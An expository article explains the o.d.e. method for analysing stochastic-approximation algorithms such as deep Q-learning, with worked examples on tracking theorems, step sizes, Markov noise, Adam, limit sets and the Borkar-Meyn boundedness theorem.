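# The o.d.e. method for analysing how neural-network reinforcement learners train

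## What is being trained, and why are its updates hard to analyse?

The o.d.e. (ordinary differential equation) method is a technique for working out where a learning algorithm ends up when it runs for a long time. Most learning algorithms change their parameters in small, noisy jumps, one per piece of data, and individual jumps are unpredictable. But the jumps have an average direction, and under the right conditions a smooth path that follows this direction has the same long-run behaviour. A differential equation describes the smooth path, and mathematicians have many more tools for such equations than for noisy jumps.

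Reinforcement learners are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The best-known reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network is deep Q-learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train networks to play seven Atari video games from raw pixels. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Reinforcement learning has since spread to robotics and to the fine-tuning of large language models, often with other algorithms. The theory of why deep Q-learning works, and why it sometimes fails, has lagged well behind its use.

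### States, actions and values

The standard model of the problem is a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it using five parts: a set of states x, a set of actions a, the probability of moving to each next state x′ after taking action a in state x, a reward r(x, a), and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

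The value function of a policy, V(x), is the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect from state x onwards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The Q-function, Q(x, a), is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, discounting keeps the total from exceeding 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.99 amounts to looking about a hundred steps ahead.

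Take a machine that is either good or worn, and an operator who can run it or repair it. Running a good machine earns 1 and wears it out half the time. Running a worn machine earns nothing and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and always results in a good machine. With γ = 0.5, an operator who always runs the machine can expect about 1.33 from a good one. An operator who runs it when good and repairs it when worn can expect 1.6, and no policy does better. The Q-function of this best policy, Q⋆, is a table with four entries:

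| State | Run | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Worn | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Anyone who has Q⋆ has the best policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest entry. The entries also have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses this:

Q⋆(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ × average over x′ of max Q⋆(x′, ·)

Here max Q⋆(x′, ·) is the largest entry in the row for state x′. For running a good machine, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.8) = 1.6, the correct value. The right-hand side also has a property that Chen and colleagues call contraction. When it is applied to any wrong table, the largest error in the new table is at most γ times the largest error in the old one. Repeating the operation therefore converges to Q⋆, provided that the transition probabilities are known.

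### From a table to a network

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without the probabilities. The agent takes action a in state x, receives the reward r, lands in some next state x′, and compares what it got with what the table predicted. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γ max Q(x′, ·) − Q(x, a)

The algorithm then moves the one entry for (x, a) a little way towards the target r + γ max Q(x′, ·):

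Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + a(n) δ

Here a alone is an action, and a(n) is the size of the nth step. Suppose the operator's table is already right and the operator runs a good machine. If the machine stays good, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8 and δ is +0.2. If it wears out, the target is 1.4 and δ is −0.2. The updates average to zero, but each one moves the table away from the right answer, so the steps have to shrink if the table is to settle.

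The theory is well developed for Q-learning with a table of values. Chen and colleagues prove that Q-learning brings all entries within ε of Q⋆ after about (states × actions)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if a simulator supplies a fresh next state for every entry at every step. They also show that plain Q-learning cannot improve on the fourth power of 1/(1−γ).

Tables do not scale, however. The input in the Atari experiments was four stacked frames of 84 × 84 grey pixels, and no table could have a row for each possible input. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network Q(x, a; θ), where θ is the list of all the network's weights. The network takes the state as its input and returns one number for each action. The update now changes the weights:

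θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) δ(n) ∇Q(x, a; θ(n))

The gradient ∇Q(x, a; θ) gives the rate at which the prediction changes with each weight. A table is the special case in which each entry is its own weight, so the gradient is 1 for the entry in use and 0 for the rest. In a network, almost every weight contributes to almost every prediction, so a step that corrects Q(x, a; θ) also changes the values of other states, including x′, whose value was used to compute the target.

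### Half a gradient

The network update looks like ordinary gradient descent on the squared error ½δ², but it isn't. The target contains θ too, and the true downhill direction is

δ [∇Q(x, a; θ) − γ ∇max Q(x′, ·; θ)]

The algorithm keeps the first term and drops the second, treating the target as a constant, which is why it is called a semi-gradient method. In code, the programmer marks the target with a "stop gradient" instruction, as in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) notes that the shortened rule is simple and avoids the double-sampling problem. The gradient of the squared average error involves a product of two averages over x′, and an unbiased estimate of it needs two independent next states from the same starting point, but an agent acting in the world gets only one.

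Each step still reduces the squared distance to the target if the target is held at its current value. But updating the weights also changes the target, so the next step reduces a different loss.

Could there be some other, cleverer loss that the update reduces all along? In general, no, and the machine is enough to show it. Keep to the best policy and update its two entries, q₁ for running a good machine and q₂ for repairing a worn one, equally often. The average changes per unit step size are

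- for q₁: 1 − 0.75 q₁ + 0.25 q₂
- for q₂: 0.5 q₁ − q₂

If these were the slopes of a single loss (with the sign reversed), the effect of q₂ on the first would equal the effect of q₁ on the second, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. The effects are 0.25 and 0.5, so no such loss exists. A loss does exist if the states are updated in proportion to how often the policy visits them, two thirds good and one third worn, because both effects are then 1/6. This is a coincidence, and it generally fails with more states. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits a 1993 paper by Barnard with the general point that such updates need not follow the slope of any loss.

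### Deep Q-learning as people run it

The practical algorithm adds exploration and replay to the bare update. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the largest predicted value. It stores each transition (x, a, r, x′) in a memory called the replay buffer. For each update it draws a minibatch, a small random sample from the buffer, and takes one step along the average of δ∇Q over the sample. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames, lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million, kept the latest million frames in the buffer and used minibatches of 32.

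The buffer addresses two problems. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, which makes them poor samples. The weights also affect what data the agent collects next. If the network currently favours moving left, the agent mostly collects experience from the left of the screen, and when the favoured action changes to moving right, the data shifts to the right too. Drawing from a long stretch of past play reduces both effects but does not remove them. *Deep Q-Learning* (Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier, 2020), the main attempt to apply the o.d.e. method to this algorithm, therefore lets the transition probabilities depend on θ.

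A later version, from 2015, added a target network, a second copy of the network with its own weights θ′. In the notation of *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025), the target becomes r + γ max Q(x′, ·; θ′), or just r if the game has ended. The algorithm copies θ into θ′ every C steps, where C is typically a few thousand. Between copies the target is fixed and the learner is doing ordinary regression, but over a whole run the target still depends on θ, with a delay.

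### The Robbins-Monro recursion

Underneath these devices is a much older scheme. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro asked how to find the point where a function h is zero when one can only measure h with noise. Their answer, which founded the field of stochastic approximation, was to take small steps along the noisy measurements:

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) [h(θ(n)) + noise]

The simplest use is estimating the mean m of a stream of numbers. The current guess θ moves towards each new number by a fraction a(n) = 1/(n+1) of the gap between them, starting from n = 0, so θ is exactly the running average. Here h(θ) = m − θ, which is zero at the mean, and the noise is each number's deviation from m.

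The step sizes must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the first condition keeps learning from ever stopping and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. The sequence 1/(n+1) satisfies both conditions.

Q-learning has this form. For a table, each update is a partial move towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation plus an error from having sampled one next state instead of averaging over all of them. That error has mean zero, a decomposition that *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) writes out in full. For a network, one defines the averaged update

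h(θ) = average of δ ∇Q(x, a; θ)

with θ held fixed and the average taken over the long-run distribution of the data. Whatever a particular step adds to h(θ) is the noise. Chen, Devraj and colleagues (2020), in *Zap Q-learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation*, start from the same formulation and describe the goal of Q-learning as finding a θ with h(θ) = 0. That is a more modest aim than minimising a loss, and it fits a semi-gradient better.

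The noise is harder to handle than in the averaging example. The noise from the random next state has mean zero at every step, whatever happened before. The noise from the choice of (x, a) does not, because an agent in one corner of a maze will probably still be near it a moment later. This second kind, called Markov noise, averages out only over many steps.

### Currents, still points and whirlpools

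If we ignore the noise and make the steps very small, the recursion turns into the limiting equation dθ/dt = h(θ), which gives a speed and a direction at every point θ. Solving it is like tracing the path of a leaf drifting on a pond with steady currents, where θ is the leaf's position and h(θ) is the current at that position.

A spot with no current is an equilibrium. It is stable if a leaf near it stays near and drifts back to it, and unstable if the slightest nudge carries off a leaf resting there. In a cycle, the current carries the leaf around the same loop forever.

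We can show that the o.d.e. settles at its equilibrium without solving it, by finding a quantity that shrinks everywhere else, such as the distance to the equilibrium. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function. In the machine example, if e₁ and e₂ are the errors in q₁ and q₂, the two average changes above become −0.75 e₁ + 0.25 e₂ and 0.5 e₁ − e₂. The size of the larger error is then a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5, which is 1 − γ. After ten units of time, it is less than one per cent of its original value. The same argument covers any finite table if Q-learning updates every entry at every step, because of the contraction in the Bellman equation.

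In true gradient descent, the loss is a Lyapunov function. This also rules out cycles, because a loss that keeps falling cannot return to its starting value. A semi-gradient learner has no such guarantee, and once a network replaces the table, the largest error need not shrink either, because correcting one prediction disturbs others. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, note that the averaged update can then cycle or diverge even without sampling noise. Better data would not fix this, because the problem is in the averaged update itself, h, which the limiting equation keeps.

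## How does a sequence of noisy updates become a smooth trajectory?

Euler's method is the simplest way to solve dθ/dt = h(θ) numerically. It starts at some point, moves with velocity h(θ) for a short time a, and repeats from the new point. This gives θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a h(θ(n)), which is almost the Robbins-Monro recursion. Borkar (2008) notes in *Stochastic Approximation* that the recursion differs only in that its time step a(n) changes with n and its measurements of h are noisy. A learning algorithm is therefore a rough numerical solver of its own limiting equation, and the o.d.e. method consists of proving that the errors from discrete steps and noise eventually become negligible.

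### A clock made of step sizes

In Euler's method a step size is a length of time, so adding up the step sizes gives a clock:

t(0) = 0, and t(n) = a(0) + a(1) + … + a(n−1)

Algorithm time is the sum of the update sizes so far. Ljung (1976) called it fictitious time in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*. If the nth update has size 1/n, algorithm time is 5.19 after 100 updates, 7.49 after 1,000 and 14.39 after a million. Each additional unit requires the total number of updates to grow about 2.7-fold.

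Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the clock runs forever. With steps of 1/n² it would never pass 1.65.

We plot each weight vector θ(n) against its time t(n) and join successive points with straight lines. The result is the interpolated trajectory θ̄(t), a continuous path that we can compare with a solution of the limiting equation.

The solution that starts from θ(0) is a poor one to compare with θ̄(t), because early steps are large and early noise can push the weights into a region where solutions lead somewhere else. The method therefore restarts the equation at each n, taking the solution yⁿ(t) that passes through θ(n) at time t(n), and compares it with θ̄(t) over a window of fixed length T.

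The tracking theorem states that, for every T, the largest gap between the two paths in the window from t(n) to t(n) + T tends to zero as n grows, with probability one. It assumes that h does not change too abruptly, the noise averages out, and the weights stay bounded. Later windows contain far more updates than early ones. With steps of 1/n and T = 2.3, the window starting at update 100 holds about 900 updates, and the one starting at update one million holds about nine million.

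### Where the gap comes from

Combes (2013), in *An introduction to stochastic approximation*, gives a complete proof in a few pages, following Borkar's book. Write M(i+1) for the noise in update i, and let k be any update inside the window. Adding up all the updates from n to k−1 gives

θ(k) = θ(n) + Σ a(i) h(θ(i)) + Σ a(i) M(i+1)

and integrating the equation over the same stretch gives

yⁿ(t(k)) = θ(n) + ∫ h(yⁿ(s)) ds

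Subtracting the o.d.e. solution from the algorithm's path cancels θ(n). The remaining difference consists of the accumulated noise, a discretisation error because the algorithm's direction is fixed during each step while the o.d.e.'s changes continuously, and a further error because h is evaluated at different points once the two paths have separated.

The running total of the noise is S(n) = a(0)M(1) + … + a(n−1)M(n). Each new term has mean zero given everything that came before, which makes S(n) a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. By the martingale convergence theorem, S(n) converges to a finite number with probability one if the variances of its terms have a finite sum. When the weights stay bounded, the variance of each term is at most a constant times a(i)², so it is enough for the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows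 without limit, but if a fair coin toss decides the sign of each term, the sum converges with probability one.

S settles at a random value that is usually not zero. This value doesn't separate the iterates from the restarted solution, because that solution begins at θ(n), which already includes all the noise up to that point. Only later changes in S can separate them, and once S has nearly settled, those changes are small in this window and every later one.

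Markov noise needs further treatment because its mean given the past is not zero. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a decomposition by Métivier and Priouret that splits each Markov noise term into a martingale term, the difference between two neighbouring terms of another sequence, and a remainder proportional to the step size. When the updates are added up, the differences almost cancel and the remainders contribute only terms proportional to the squared step sizes.

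The discretisation error also depends on squared step sizes. Suppose the solution moves at a speed of at most K during the window, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the time a(i) that update i takes, the solution travels at most K a(i), so h changes by at most L K a(i). The update keeps using the starting value of h for this whole time, which adds an error of at most L K a(i)². The sum of these errors from update n onwards shrinks to zero as n grows.

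Let δ be a bound on the noise and discretisation error together. Then

gap(k) ≤ δ + L [a(n) gap(n) + … + a(k−1) gap(k−1)]

In the worst case, the gap starts at δ and each step multiplies it by 1 + L a(i), which is at most e^(L a(i)). Over the whole window these factors multiply to at most e^(LT), so the gap never exceeds δe^(LT), a result known as Gronwall's inequality. For a fixed window, e^(LT) is constant, though possibly huge, so the gap goes to zero as δ does. The straight lines between updates add an error proportional to the step size, which also vanishes. The argument needs a finite window because e^(LT) grows without limit as T does.

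### One state, worked through

Take an agent that never leaves a single state, receives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1 at every step, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The true value of the state is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The learner has one weight, θ, which is its estimate of this value, and the nth TD update adds (r + 0.5θ − θ)/n to it. Averaging over the reward gives the limiting equation

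dθ/dt = 1 − θ/2

Its only equilibrium is θ = 2, and over a time t the distance from 2 shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/2).

From update 100 to update 1,000, algorithm time advances by 1/101 + … + 1/1,000 = 2.298, so under the equation the error shrinks to e^(−1.149) = 0.3169 of its size. In the recursion without noise, update n multiplies the error by 1 − 1/(2n), and the product of the 900 factors is 0.3166. If the estimate is 0 after 100 updates, it is 1.366 after 1,000 under the equation and 1.367 under the noise-free recursion.

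Noise matters more here than discretisation. The total variance of the noise after update 100 is 1/101² + 1/102² + …, or just under 0.01, so its standard deviation is about 0.1. The actual gap is smaller because the pull towards 2 shrinks each disturbance over time. The standard deviation of the gap peaks at about 0.06 near update 270 and is below 0.05 by update 1,000. Gronwall's inequality does not account for this pull. It multiplies the accumulated noise of 0.1 by e^(LT), which is about 3.2 here, to give a bound of about 0.3. That bound is good enough for a proof but several times too large as an estimate.

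The match gets worse if the comparison starts earlier:

| Start after update | Algorithm time to update 1,000 | Error left in the equation | Error left in the noise-free recursion | Standard deviation of noise to come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.485 | 0.0391 | 0.0357 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 4.557 | 0.1025 | 0.1012 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.298 | 0.3169 | 0.3166 | 0.10 |

If the equation and the noise-free recursion start together after update 1, they end up about 9 per cent apart, compared with 0.1 per cent if they start after update 100. The early steps are too big to approximate smooth motion closely. Update 2 has size ½ and cuts the error to 0.75 of its size, while the equation, running for half a unit of time, cuts it only to 0.78. At update 101 the two factors agree to within about 0.00001. The noise is also much larger at the start, because update 2 passes on half of the random part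 of the reward, while update 101 passes on about a hundredth.

The example also shows how slowly algorithm time can advance. With steps of 1/n, algorithm time after n updates is roughly the logarithm of n, so the error in the equation's solution falls as 1/n^(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many updates. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many. The tracking theorem still holds, but running that many updates is impractical.

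Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^0.6, make the clock t(n) run much faster. *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method* (Katselis, 2026) bounds the expected squared distance from an equilibrium that attracts exponentially fast. The bound is a constant times e^(−λt(n)) plus a constant times a(n), where λ depends on the strength of the attraction. It holds for steps of 1/n^s with any s between ½ and 1. For steps of exactly 1/n, the attraction must be strong enough, which in the one-state example means γ must be below 0.5.

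### What the weights converge to

Tracking over finite windows is weaker than following one trajectory forever. Each window compares the weights with a new trajectory that starts from their current position, and the errors shrink but never stop. The limit set, the set of points that the weights keep coming back to, can therefore be one that no single trajectory would trace.

Benaim (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, showed that with probability one the weights converge to an internally chain transitive set of the limiting equation. This set is closed, bounded and invariant, meaning that the trajectory through any of its points stays inside it for all time, past and future. It must also be possible to get from any point of the set to any other by following the equation inside the set and making finitely many small jumps, however tiny we require the jumps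 to be and however long we require the stretches between them to last. *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, that the set is connected and no smaller part of it attracts the points around that part.

A single equilibrium passes this test, and so does a cycle. A path from an unstable equilibrium to a stable one, taken together with both equilibria, fails because there is no way back to the unstable one.

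A less obvious case is a circular channel where the current always runs clockwise but drops to zero at one spot. Every leaf in the channel ends up at that spot, but the slightest nudge past it sends the leaf all the way round again. The whole circle is therefore internally chain transitive, and weights whose average updates follow this current could keep circling, however faint the noise becomes. Combes warns that the algorithm may not converge even if every solution of the equation converges to the same point.

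Benaim's example is a circle with two still points. He also proved a converse, that for any set of this kind, some recursion with vanishing disturbances has exactly that set as its limit set, so such cases are not a weakness of his proof. Ruling out the endless circling takes a further assumption, such as step sizes that shrink fast enough compared with the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. This works because the weights then end up following a single true trajectory.

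Some extra conditions guarantee that the weights converge to a single equilibrium. This happens if the weights keep returning to a closed, bounded region from which every trajectory leads to the same stable equilibrium. It also happens if the equilibria are isolated points and some Lyapunov function falls along every trajectory that doesn't start at one of them. The small jumps don't change this result, because they raise the function by less than it falls during each long drift. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) applies this reasoning to AdamW, a widely used rule for updating neural-network weights. It shows that a limit set is internally chain transitive, then uses an energy function to show that the set contains only equilibria.

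When an equation has several stable equilibria, which one the algorithm reaches depends on chance. Borkar illustrates this with an urn that receives one red or black ball at a time. The probability p(x) that the next ball is red depends on the present fraction x of red balls, so x follows a Robbins-Monro recursion with h(x) = p(x) − x. Suppose p(x) > x whenever x is above some threshold, and p(x) < x whenever x is below it. Then all-red and all-black are both stable, the threshold is unstable, and one colour comes to dominate the urn. The economist Brian Arthur used this model to explain how VHS beat Betamax. *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula* (2015) notes that, in general, each stable equilibrium has a positive probability of being the limit, so except in special cases nobody can ensure that the algorithm converges to a chosen one.

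Ljung's report gives the example of a classifier that sorts incoming numbers into two groups, keeps a running mean of each group, and places its threshold halfway between the two means. Ljung gave it numbers that clustered around −2, except for 1 per cent, the errors it was meant to catch, which clustered around +2. The limiting equation has two stable equilibria. One puts the threshold at 0, which is correct, and the other puts it at about −1.8, in the middle of the main cluster, where the classifier rejects over a third of the good numbers. In simulation the bad threshold appeared only after several runs, and Ljung remarked that simulations alone might have tempted one to conclude that the classifier always works. Solving the equation numerically revealed both outcomes at once.

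### How the method developed

The method grew out of this kind of classifier. Ljung (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that in 1970, as a new doctoral student in Lund, he was simulating self-learning classifiers that sometimes converged and sometimes diverged. Whether they converged turned out to depend on how a certain function changed sign around the expected answer. With only one weight, this matches the condition for a stable equilibrium, which is that h is positive just below the equilibrium and negative just above it.

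Borkar credits Derevitskii and Fradkov (1974) with pioneering the approach, and Ljung with extending it and bringing it to engineers. Ljung's 1977 article contained three main results. First, the algorithm converges to a stable equilibrium if it keeps returning to that equilibrium's region of attraction. Second, if there is noise in every direction, the algorithm can converge only to stable equilibria. Third, the probability that the weights stray from the o.d.e.'s trajectory by more than a given distance falls towards zero as the comparison starts later.

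In a 1978 book, Kushner and Clark separated the proof that the weights track the o.d.e. from the probabilistic analysis of the noise. Their lemma, as Benaim presents it, assumes that the weights stay bounded, that any bias in the updates dies away, and that the noise accumulated over a window of fixed length vanishes as the window moves later. Probability is needed only to check the noise condition for a particular algorithm, so the same tracking proof can cover different kinds of noise.

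For almost twenty years the main theorems concerned convergence to an equilibrium. Benaim wanted to analyse new learning rules for neural networks whose averaged update, like that of a semi-gradient learner, was not the gradient of any loss, so he asked what could be said without assuming anything about the o.d.e.'s behaviour. His answer was the limit-set theorem, which he developed further with Morris Hirsch. Borkar's 2008 book (second edition 2022) gives a compact treatment centred on the theorem and is often cited in later work on reinforcement learning.

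Later extensions loosen the conditions on the updates and the data. *Remarks on Differential Inclusion Limits of Stochastic Approximation* (Borkar and Shah, 2023) treats algorithms whose averaged update is discontinuous. The limiting equation is then replaced by a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point, and the limit-set theorem still holds. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (Borkar, 2026) treats data that can depend on their entire past, as the inputs to a transformer's attention mechanism do in principle. Such data may fall into one of several long-run regimes, and the regime determines which equation the weights follow.

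## What must hold for the algorithm to follow the equation?

The tracking theorem depends on four conditions, which appear in nearly the same form across analyses of learning algorithms. The table gives the usual versions, with the first three as Katselis lists them. M(n+1) is the noise in update n, ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and K and L are constants.

| Condition | Standard form |
| --- | --- |
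| Step sizes | Σ a(n) is infinite and Σ a(n)² is finite |
| Noise | Given the past, M(n+1) has mean zero and ‖M(n+1)‖² has a mean of at most K(1 + ‖θ(n)‖²) |
| Smoothness | ‖h(θ) − h(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair θ, θ′ |
| Boundedness | With probability one, ‖θ(n)‖ stays below some finite number, which may differ from run to run |

Deep Q-learning, as people usually run it, breaks the first three, and the fourth is hard to prove for it.

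### Step sizes

If the step sizes have a finite sum, the algorithm follows the equation for only a finite time and can stop short of the equilibrium. Suppose the agent that never leaves its one state, whose true value is 2 with γ = 0.5, learns with steps of 1/n² and no noise. Update n multiplies the error by 1 − 1/(2n²), and the product of all these factors is about 0.36, so about 36% of the starting error remains however long the run lasts.

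The requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum limits the noise. Over a window of length T, noise with variance 1 at each step adds up to a variance of about T times the current step size, so the gap between the algorithm and the equation is small in a typical window whenever the step sizes shrink to zero. The tracking theorem uses the finite sum to show that the gap is small in every late window.

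Most deep reinforcement learning code uses a constant step size a, because a step size that has become tiny cannot keep up with data that are still changing. Constant steps have an infinite sum, as the method requires, but the sum of their squares is also infinite. The tracking argument still works within one window, except that the accumulated noise now has a variance of about Ta in every window. The gap between the weights and the equation's solution is small if a is small, and it doesn't shrink as the run goes on. The weights follow the equation towards the equilibrium and then fluctuate around it.

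For the one-state learner, each update multiplies the average error by 1 − a/2, and the variance of the estimate levels off at a/(1 − a/4):

| Constant step size | Updates needed to halve the error | Standard deviation while hovering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 138 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 0.03 |

A step ten times smaller reduces the hovering about threefold, but the weights take ten times as long to get near the equilibrium. The pattern is general. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if every trajectory converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast, the long-run mean squared error is at most a constant times the step size a, as long as a is small enough and the conditions of their boundedness theorem hold. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026)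 bounds the mean fourth power of the error by a constant times a² once the effect of the starting point has died away, so large excursions are rare. But if the equation has several stable equilibria, noise that never fades may eventually carry the weights from one to another.

With Markov noise, the weights can also hover around a point that is not the equation's equilibrium. Suppose half of the updates add the step size a to a single weight θ, and the other half shrink θ by a fraction a. The averaged update is h(θ) = (1 − θ)/2, so the equilibrium is 1. If a fresh coin toss decides each update, the long-run average of θ is exactly 1. If each kind of update instead comes in runs that last ten updates on average, the long-run average is 1 + 4a, or 1.04 when a is 0.01. The weight tends to be high during a run of additions and low during a run of shrinking, and h leaves out this correlation because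 it is an average over the data with θ held fixed.

*Markov Chain Variance Estimation* (2024) notes the same contrast for linear updates in general, where Markov noise leaves a lasting bias and independent noise leaves none. Averaging the weights over a long run removes their fluctuation but not the bias. For contractive updates with Markov noise, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) gives a floor on the mean squared error of order *a* log(1/*a*), which is larger than the floor for independent noise by a factor of log(1/*a*).

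Shrinking the step size removes both problems in the long run. Borkar and colleagues proved that with steps of 1/n^s, for s strictly between ½ and 1, the average of all the weight vectors so far has the smallest possible asymptotic variance.

### Adam follows a different equation

Practitioners usually pass the raw update through an optimiser such as Adam, which, for each weight, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. This changes the averaged update and therefore the limiting equation.

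*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) gives the new averaged update, the mean of that ratio at fixed θ, and local conditions under which Adam converges to a point where this mean is zero. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) analyses how far such points lie from the points where the ordinary averaged gradient is zero.

Adam can shift the value that an estimate approaches. As an extreme case, suppose a learner estimates the mean of a reward that is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, so that the mean is 1. If both of Adam's running averages keep only the latest gradient, the ratio that sets each step is practically always +1 or −1, and the estimate moves towards the median, which is 0. With its usual settings, Adam averages over many gradients and the shift is much smaller.

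*Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026) describes the random error that remains when Adam converges to a point where its averaged update is zero. These analyses assume independent samples, so they do not yet cover the correlated data an agent collects as it acts.

### Noise that averages out

The table's condition allows the variance of the noise to grow with the squared length of the weights. *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) uses the term multiplicative noise for this case and additive noise when the bound is fixed. TD learning needs the multiplicative condition because part of its noise comes from the predicted value of a random next state, which scales with the weights.

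Some limit on the variance is necessary. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without one. Its recursion has a single weight θ, steps of 1/n^(3/4) and noise with mean zero. The average update is 1 − θ, so every solution of the limiting equation goes to 1. The noise comes in rare spikes, where update n raises the weight by n^(1/4) with probability 1/n and otherwise shrinks it slightly.

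Each time the run doubles in length, there is an even chance of at least one more spike. The spikes also grow, reaching 10 at update 10,000 and 100 at update 100 million. Although the step sizes satisfy both requirements, the weight eventually exceeds every bound with probability one.

Markov noise averages out only if the data eventually stop depending on where the agent started. If an agent starts in one of two rooms with no door between them, its long-run averages depend on the starting room, so each room has its own limiting equation. If the agent can reach every state and keeps revisiting them all, the correlation between successive samples slows the averaging but does not prevent it.

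*Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives convergence rates for contractive updates on Markov data, such as Q-learning with a table and TD learning with linear predictions. If the step size at update n is proportional to 1/n^s, with s strictly between ½ and 1, then with probability one the squared error falls faster than 1/n^ζ for every ζ below 2s − 1. At s = 0.8, ζ can be arbitrarily close to 0.6. The only earlier result for this setting gave an exponent of 0.2 at s = 0.8 and did not apply when s was 2/3 or less.

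With steps of exactly 1/n, the exponent also depends on the contraction factor. If that factor is 0.99, the guaranteed exponent stays below 0.02. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) bounds the probability of a large error for general step sizes and data with finitely many states.

An agent that sees only part of the state, or only some features computed from it, produces data that are not Markov. Borkar compares such data with a Markov process whose successive pairs have the same joint distribution. If the original data are stationary, the recursion behaves as if it were running on this Markov process, apart from an error that vanishes over time, so the Markov assumption is less restrictive than it seems.

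### A smooth averaged update

Without the smoothness condition, the equation may not define a single trajectory for all time. The equation dθ/dt = 2√θ, started at 0, has one solution that stays at 0 and another that grows as t². The equation dθ/dt = θ², started at 1, reaches infinity at time 1.

The max in the Q-learning target causes no problem here. The maximum of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change among them, so max Q(x′, ·; θ) can have a kink where two actions tie but stays continuous. Greedy action selection is more troublesome, because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change which data the agent collects.

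The ReLU activation function outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The semi-gradient contains this slope, so the update for any one sample jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. If states vary continuously, the jump occurs at different weights for different states, and averaging over states mostly smooths it out. Averaging over a finite replay buffer leaves many small jumps. In that case, one can replace the equation with a differential inclusion or use smooth activations such as tanh.

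The bigger difficulty is that the table's condition uses a single L for all possible weights. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) notes that this implies the update grows at most linearly with the length of the weight vector, but updates in deep networks can grow much faster. If the weights never leave some bounded region, though, a smooth h has a finite L inside that region, which is enough for the tracking proof. For a smooth deep network, the third condition therefore follows from the fourth.

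### Boundedness and the Borkar-Meyn theorem

Boundedness is the one condition that nobody can check from the algorithm's settings, because it concerns the whole run. It is also close to what the analysis is meant to prove. The tracking proof relies on it throughout to keep the noise variance, the speed of the solution and L finite.

With a suitable Lyapunov function, one can prove both that the algorithm's iterates stay bounded and that they converge. Katselis assumes a function that lies between two multiples of the squared distance to the equilibrium, has bounded curvature, and decreases along solutions of the equation at a rate proportional to its value. Such a function is often hard to find.

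Borkar and Meyn found a way that needs only a simpler equation. They rescale the averaged update, replacing h(θ) with h(cθ)/c, and let c grow without limit. For the one-state learner, h(θ) = 1 − θ/2, so

h(cθ)/c = 1/c − θ/2 → −θ/2

The reward term disappears because it is negligible when the weights are huge. For tabular Q-learning that updates every entry at every step, this leaves Q-learning with all rewards set to zero, in which the largest absolute value in the table shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − γ.

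The theorem assumes the table's conditions on the steps, the noise and the smoothness of h. It also assumes that h(cθ)/c approaches a limit h∞(θ) as c grows, and that the origin is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dθ/dt = h∞(θ). Under these assumptions, the weights stay bounded with probability one from any starting point. If the original equation also has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory, the weights converge to it.

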